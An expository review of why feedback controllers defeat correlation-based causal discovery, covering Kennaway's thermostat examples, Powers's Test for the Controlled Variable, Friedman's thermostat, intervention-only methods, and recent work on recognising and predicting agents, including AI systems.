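In the short run, the engine's speed affects the angle of the governor's arms. The angle sets the steam flow, which together with the workload determines whether the engine speeds up or slows down. Once the engine has settled, the steam must exactly balance the workload. The workload therefore fixes the steam flow, the steam flow fixes the angle, and the angle fixes the speed. The arrow runs from speed to angle in the short-term model, but from angle to speed in the equilibrium model.

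Weinberger then unfolds the short-term model, giving each variable a separate copy at each time step, up to step 100, by which time the engine has recovered from any brief jolt. A chain of arrows runs from the workload at step 0 to the speed at step 100, but a momentary change in the workload does not affect the later speed. This violates Faithfulness, but only because the unfolding extends a short-term model to the equilibrium time scale. The short-term model is correct until the engine recovers, and the equilibrium model, which does not represent brief jolts, is correct afterwards.

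Weinberger goes further and suggests that such failures make causal inference possible. If every small disturbance had a lasting effect, nearly everything would depend on nearly everything else. Because feedback cancels most of these effects, people can describe large-scale causes without tracking every detail. On this view, turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat is not a cause of the room's long-run temperature.

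The reply works well for one result above. Setting dO/dt to zero in Example 1 gives P = R and O = R − D, so at equilibrium D determines O and has no effect on P. The PC algorithm found this structure from limited data, except that it could not determine the direction of the arrow between O and D. The link between D and O is enough to predict next winter's fuel bill from the weather, but predicting what happens to the house if the furnace fails requires the short-term model.

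More data makes the result worse, because once there is enough to detect the correlation of 0.043, the algorithm returns O → D ← P. This graph is wrong at both time scales, since no other variable affects the disturbance. An analyst can avoid the error only by knowing that the small correlation results from imperfect control.

Example 5 is also difficult because its disturbances are ten times faster than the controller, so the equilibrium model does not apply, yet O and P are still uncorrelated at any given moment. Weinberger's short-term model can handle this if the analyst has closely spaced readings, because each change in O is proportional to P. Kennaway overstates the case in concluding that no observational method can find a link to a variable that correlates with nothing else. That is true only for readings without a usable time order. But many data sets consist of such readings, including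 one measurement per cell or per patient, and Weinberger's reply does not help with them.

Weinberger also discusses Boone (2021), who argues that homeostasis violates the assumption that causal graphs have no loops, rather than Faithfulness. Weinberger finds this plausible but notes that Boone does not explain how to interpret the loops, and that allowing them requires a new definition of d-separation. Even with loops allowed, O and P in Example 1 have arrows between them, so their zero correlation would still violate Faithfulness. The capacitor example also violates Faithfulness, and its graph has a single arrow and no loop.

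### Other sources of near-independence, and a recent benchmark

Systems other than controllers also hide causal links without fine tuning. *When Dependence Disappears* extends its point about predators and prey to nonlinear systems in general. A nonlinear effect can change sign with the state of the system and average out to zero, whereas a linear effect has the same slope everywhere and vanishes only if that slope is zero.

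The preprint supports this with a theorem about *mixing* systems, which gradually lose all trace of their starting state. In such a system, the value of any variable now is nearly independent of the value of any variable far enough in the future. The theorem is correct, but it concerns long delays, so it supports Kennaway's point about slow sampling more than the claim that direct effects average out. The argument also explains only missing links, not a correlation as strong as the −0.999 between O and D.

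As a remedy, the preprint recommends *convergent cross mapping*, which does not rely on correlations. The method treats several successive readings of one variable, Y, as a description of the whole system's state. It then checks whether moments with similar recent values of Y also had similar values of X. Critics have found that it can fail when variables move in synchrony, when they share a seasonal driver, or when the data are noisy or short. Noise is a particular concern with a good controller, because P hardly moves.

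Benchmarks do not yet show how well discovery methods work on data from systems with controllers. *TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) tested ten time-series methods against 33 violated assumptions in about 30 million runs. It violated Faithfulness by making simultaneous effects cancel, making delayed effects cancel, and shrinking effects almost to zero. None of these tests uses a controller, so a method that scores well on them could still fail on data from a system controlled by a thermostat.

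Another of their results does bear on time scale, since nearly every method did much worse when it searched only for delays shorter than the real ones. The average error of Varlingam, the best single method for delayed effects, rose from 0.41 to 0.78, but only to 0.43 when it searched for delays that were too long. An analyst who is unsure how quickly a system responds should therefore allow for long delays.

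Stein and colleagues deliberately left out feedback loops. They argue that a system can have a loop at one time scale and none at another, which makes it hard to say what the right answer is. They also argue that there is no meaningful way to increase the violation in steps. For controllers, the disturbance rejection ratio would provide those steps, because raising the gain in Example 1 increases the ratio without changing the real graph.

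## Finding what a system controls and how much influence it has

A controller removes most of the correlations that a passive observer relies on, but someone who can also disturb the system can treat a missing correlation as evidence. If a disturbance should move a variable and the variable does not move, something may be holding it there. William Powers developed this idea into the *Test for the Controlled Variable*, which Kennaway recommends for finding controllers that the analyst does not yet know about.

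### The Test for the Controlled Variable

Suppose someone puts a lit candle near a room thermostat. The flame warms the air there slightly, the furnace cuts back, and that air returns to its set temperature while the rest of the room gets colder. Kennaway uses this example to show how a hidden controller can confuse an experimenter. The test has six steps, and a visitor who doesn't know about the thermostat could make a mistake at any of them.

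1. Choose a variable and a disturbance with a visible causal path between them. A flame heats the air around it, so the air at the thermostat qualifies. With the candle behind a closed door, that air would also stay at the same temperature, but only because no heat reached it.
2. Predict how far the variable would move without control. Without a prediction, anything sluggish looks controlled. A candle barely warms a thick stone wall in an hour, and no controller is involved.
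3. Apply the disturbance, keeping it small and slow enough for the controller to handle. On a warm day the furnace is already off and cannot cut back any further, so the candle heats the thermostat and the visitor misses the controller. A match held to the thermostat for two seconds has the same result, because the furnace responds too late.
4. Compare the movement with the prediction. In Example 1, P would move by one unit for each unit of D if nothing controlled it, but the regression slope of P on D is only about 0.002. A visitor whose only thermometer is across the room would see the temperature fall and might conclude that candles cool rooms.
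5. Look for something that changes in a way that opposes the disturbance. The furnace does, and the visitor might start searching for the sensor with which it detects candles. There isn't one. A crowd of people or a spell of warm weather near the thermostat would have the same effect, so trying a second source of heat exposes the mistake.
6. Try rival candidates for P and R. The visitor can put thermometers around the room and heat different parts of it in turn. Only the air at the thermostat holds steady every time, and the temperature it returns to is an estimate of R, provided nobody turns the dial during the test.

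The last two steps are usually the hardest. As Kennaway notes, it is easy to show that mammals control their deep body temperature but harder to find what they sense it with.

Passing the first four steps does not prove that there is a controller. Something nailed down would pass them too, which is why the fifth step matters. Blom and Mooij's bathtub is not a control system by Kennaway's standard, but it would pass even the fifth step, because the falling water level opposes the effect of a wider drain.

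### An experiment with a rubber band

In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) studied how well people can identify what someone else is controlling. They used a demonstration that Powers devised, in which a demonstrator and a volunteer each hold a pen in one loop of a knotted, figure-of-eight rubber band and draw on a whiteboard. The demonstrator moves one pen freely, while the volunteer has private instructions to keep the knot over a dot in the middle of the board. The knot's position is P, the dot sets R, the volunteer's pen is O and the demonstrator's pen is D.

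Viewers watched a 32-second video of this and guessed what the volunteer's instructions were.

| Viewers | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, visitors to a university open day | 102 | 0 |
| Study 2, online, new to the demonstration | 203 | 26 |
| Study 3, asked to watch the knot | 40 | 5 |
| Study 3, asked to watch the volunteer's pen | 39 | 4 |

Many viewers thought the volunteer was copying the demonstrator, doing the opposite, or drawing something, such as a pair of boxing kangaroos. They were describing the volunteer's output. Watching the knot didn't help, perhaps because it hardly moved and there was little to notice.

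Willett and colleagues then modelled the volunteer as two leaky integrating controllers, one for horizontal and one for vertical position. They gave the model the demonstrator's pen movements and adjusted its gains, speeds and references to fit the volunteer's. The model's pen movements correlated with the real ones at 0.98, with a typical error of 3% of the range. With the references set at the dot, the error was 7%. The best fit offset the references from the dot by 32 pixels horizontally and 10 vertically, and the researchers concluded that the volunteer was lining up the knot and the dot as they appeared from an angle. This illustrates the sixth step of the test, because the best candidate for P turned out to be the volunteer's view of the knot and not its position on the board.

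The close fit is weaker evidence about the volunteer's goal than it seems. When control is good, the output mirrors the disturbance, so a model in which the volunteer mirrors the other pen would probably fit nearly as well. We know the goal because the demonstrator assigned it. An observer who did not know the instructions could test for it by tying a thread to the knot and tugging, since only a volunteer who was controlling the knot would compensate.

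Computer versions of the task replace the knot with a cursor, which the user keeps on a target by moving a mouse. The correlation between cursor and mouse is close to zero. The online demonstration *Stimulus-Response vs. Control* applies the same disturbance twice during a run so that users can compare their responses. If the cursor's position determined the hand's movements, similar hand movements both times would require similar cursor movements.

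### Four measures of influence

After finding a controller, an analyst can ask how much influence it has. Kennaway does not compare measures of influence, but the equations of Example 1 are simple enough that we can calculate several, and their results conflict.

| Measure | Result in Example 1 |
|---|---|
| Correlate O with P | 0.002 |
| Add 1 to the output and leave the loop running | P jumps by 1, then loses 99% of the change within 0.05 seconds |
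| Hold the output at 0 | The standard deviation of P rises about 23-fold, from 0.043 to 1 |
| Raise R by 1 | P settles 1 higher |

The correlation measures how well the current output predicts the current value of P, which is hardly at all. Adding to the output has no lasting effect on P because the controller cancels the addition as it would any other disturbance. Holding the output constant shows how much variation in P the controller had been preventing, and changing R shows how far someone who can set R can steer P.

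Even the last two can differ, because a controller that barely reduces the effect of disturbances can still determine the average of P. In the fast version of Example 1, where the disturbance changes too quickly for the controller to keep up, holding the output constant widens the spread of P by only about 2%. But raising R by 1 raises the average of P by 1, once the controller has had a few seconds to settle.

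### Friedman's thermostat

Economists call this problem *Friedman's thermostat*, after Milton Friedman's comparison of a central bank to a thermostat. Inflation is P, the bank's target is R, its interest rate is O, and oil prices and other shocks make up D. If the bank keeps inflation near the target, inflation has almost no correlation with the interest rate. An economist studying this data could conclude that interest rates do not affect inflation and that the bank keeps changing them for no reason. If the bank acted on this conclusion and froze its rate, inflation would start to follow the shocks.

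The blog post *Causation does not necessarily imply correlation* (2026) reproduces a similar story from the economist Scott Cunningham. A sailor crosses a windy lake in a straight line by constantly adjusting the rudder. An onlooker sees the rudder move while the boat's course stays the same, and concludes the rudder is broken.

Including the shocks in the regression solves the problem if the economist can measure all of them, but it fails badly if a few are missing. In Kennaway's Example 3, a tenth of the disturbance's variance is unmeasured. A regression of P on the output and the measured disturbance should give a coefficient of 1 for each, but the example's variances imply that both would be about 0.02. The output also responds to the unmeasured shocks, which hides its effect on P.

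Real central banks control inflation much less tightly than this, partly because interest rates take many months to act, so real data are less misleading. A change of target is a better guide to the bank's power, because P follows R, but it shows the effect of the bank's policy as a whole, not of the interest rate alone.

### What happens when an experimenter forces P

A hard intervention is the standard way to settle a causal question, but it is awkward to use on P because the controller is also acting to set it. Kennaway describes two possible outcomes.

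An experimenter who overpowers the controller drives it into a state it would never normally reach. Holding a hair dryer to the thermostat shuts off the furnace and leaves the house freezing, which reveals little about how the system behaves on an ordinary day. In Example 1, forcing P to 1 while R is 0 makes the output fall by 100 units a second for as long as the force lasts, whereas in normal operation the output rarely goes more than 3 units from zero. The rate of this fall reveals the gain of the idealised controller, but a real furnace would reach its limit and stay there.

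If the controller is stronger, P goes back to its reference and the experimenter has only added a disturbance. This is more like attaching "a prosthesis" to the causal graph, in Kennaway's phrase, than performing surgery on it. The weak push is still useful because the Test for the Controlled Variable requires it.

### Finding arrows from interventions alone

Other variables are easier to force, and a recent method finds arrows using interventions alone. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) designed it in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* to cope with path cancellation. It uses a variable's *most immediate children*, the variables it affects directly and by no other route. Any variable that affects something has at least one. A single route leaves nothing to cancel, so they assume that a most immediate child always responds when someone forces its parent. They assume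 the same when the experimenter holds other variables fixed, which can block other routes and so turn more variables into most immediate children.

Take the earlier example in which X raises Y by six units through M and lowers it by six directly. The method finds the hidden arrow as follows:

1. Force each variable in turn and record what changes. Forcing X changes M, and forcing M changes Y, but forcing X does not change Y.
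2. Join these results into chains. X is upstream of M and M is upstream of Y, so X → Y becomes a candidate arrow.
3. Test each candidate by forcing the other possible parents of its target and then forcing the suspected cause as well. With M held, raising X by one unit lowers Y by six, so the arrow stays.

Mazaheri and colleagues simulated 30 random systems of ten variables. When each intervention shifted its target by ten times the standard deviation of the noise, and the new method could force any number of variables at once, its graphs had about 4 errors on average. Two methods that rely partly on correlations made roughly 15 to 19 errors in systems with built-in cancellation. When the interventions were only one standard deviation, no method had a clear advantage. The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, because only it could use extra experiments that forced several variables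 together.

The researchers say cancellation is very likely in practice because control systems form. But they assume the graph has no loops, which excludes feedback controllers, and no hidden common causes. They do not cite Kennaway or test the method on a controller, but Example 1 is easy to check by hand.

The disturbance D has only one child, P, so P should respond when an experimenter forces D. Suppose the experimenter forces D to 0, lets the system settle, then forces D to 1 and lets it settle again. P settles at 0 both times, while O settles at 0 and then at −1. The key condition therefore fails for settled values. If the experimenter also holds O at 0, P settles at 0 and then at 1, which reveals the arrow from D to P.

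The formal condition has a small loophole because it compares the whole distribution of P with and without the intervention, and forcing D to a constant value removes the tiny fluctuations that P normally has. A very sensitive test could detect this change, but the test that Mazaheri and colleagues used in their simulations detects only changes in the average, which stays at 0.

The first two steps still give correct results in Example 1. Forcing D changes O, forcing O changes P, and forcing P changes O, so D is upstream of the other two variables, which are upstream of each other. The algorithm then stops because it has to order causes before effects, which is impossible in a loop. Its individual tests would still work if run anyway. D moves P when O is held fixed, but does not move O when P is held fixed, and O and P each move the other when D is held fixed. The remaining arrows are D →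 P ⇄ O, which is the real graph.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proves that an experimenter can find every arrow in a causal graph, whether or not the graph has loops, by forcing all the variables except one and changing the forced values one at a time. The proof follows almost directly from the definition of an arrow. The difficulty in practice is keeping P at its forced value despite the controller's action.

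### Identifying agents and predicting what they will do

Kenton and colleagues mainly aim to recognise agents, including AI systems that pursue goals. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different consequences. One of their examples is a mouse on ice that can go left or right, with cheese usually on the right. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left and lets the mouse learn about it, the mouse changes direction. The mouse would also adapt to a change in how it slips on the ice, but only while its position affects whether it gets the cheese. This shows that the cheese is its goal and its position is only a means.

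By this definition a thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, an AI system trained by trial and error is generally not an agent once it stops learning, but they count the system together with its training process as one.

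The thermostat therefore passes Powers's test, which changes the disturbance, but fails Kenton and colleagues' test, which changes what the output does. Reversing the effect of the output in Example 1 would make the controller increase any error about 150-fold in 0.05 seconds. Kenton and colleagues mention cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, as a forerunner of their definition, but they do not cite Kennaway or compare the two tests. They also rely on experiments and leave the discovery of agents from purely observational data to future work. Kennaway's examples suggest one reason that will be hard, since an agent that controls its goal variable well may leave almost no correlation between that variable and its actions.

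Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can infer from an agent's behaviour alone. They assume that the agent has an internal causal model and picks the action that is best according to its model. They also assume that the model correctly predicts each action's effects in the environment where the observer watches the agent.

Even then, the observer may be unable to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the observer wants to know what it would choose for patients taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models fit all the observations equally well. In one, the first treatment works for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%, so the AI's choice would depend on which model it had.

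Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out at least one action after a known intervention of this kind. Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the possibilities. But the observer cannot rule out any action if the agent learns that part of its environment has changed without learning how, and the observer has no data from the new environment. Behaviour alone cannot establish whether an agent believes its decisions are fair, if fairness is defined by what would have happened to the same person in a different group. An observer can, however, use behaviour to bound how much harm the agent expects to cause.

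Bellot and colleagues do not cite Kennaway either. Their observer's limits arise because different internal models can produce the same behaviour, not because a controller has removed the correlations. Their theorems do not cover Example 1, since they exclude loops and require data on every action in every situation. Good controllers may rarely provide such data. In Example 1, the output almost always stays within about 0.1 of −D, so the record contains almost no examples of the controller responding differently to the same disturbance. To see any, an observer would have to force the output or disturb the system faster than it can respond.
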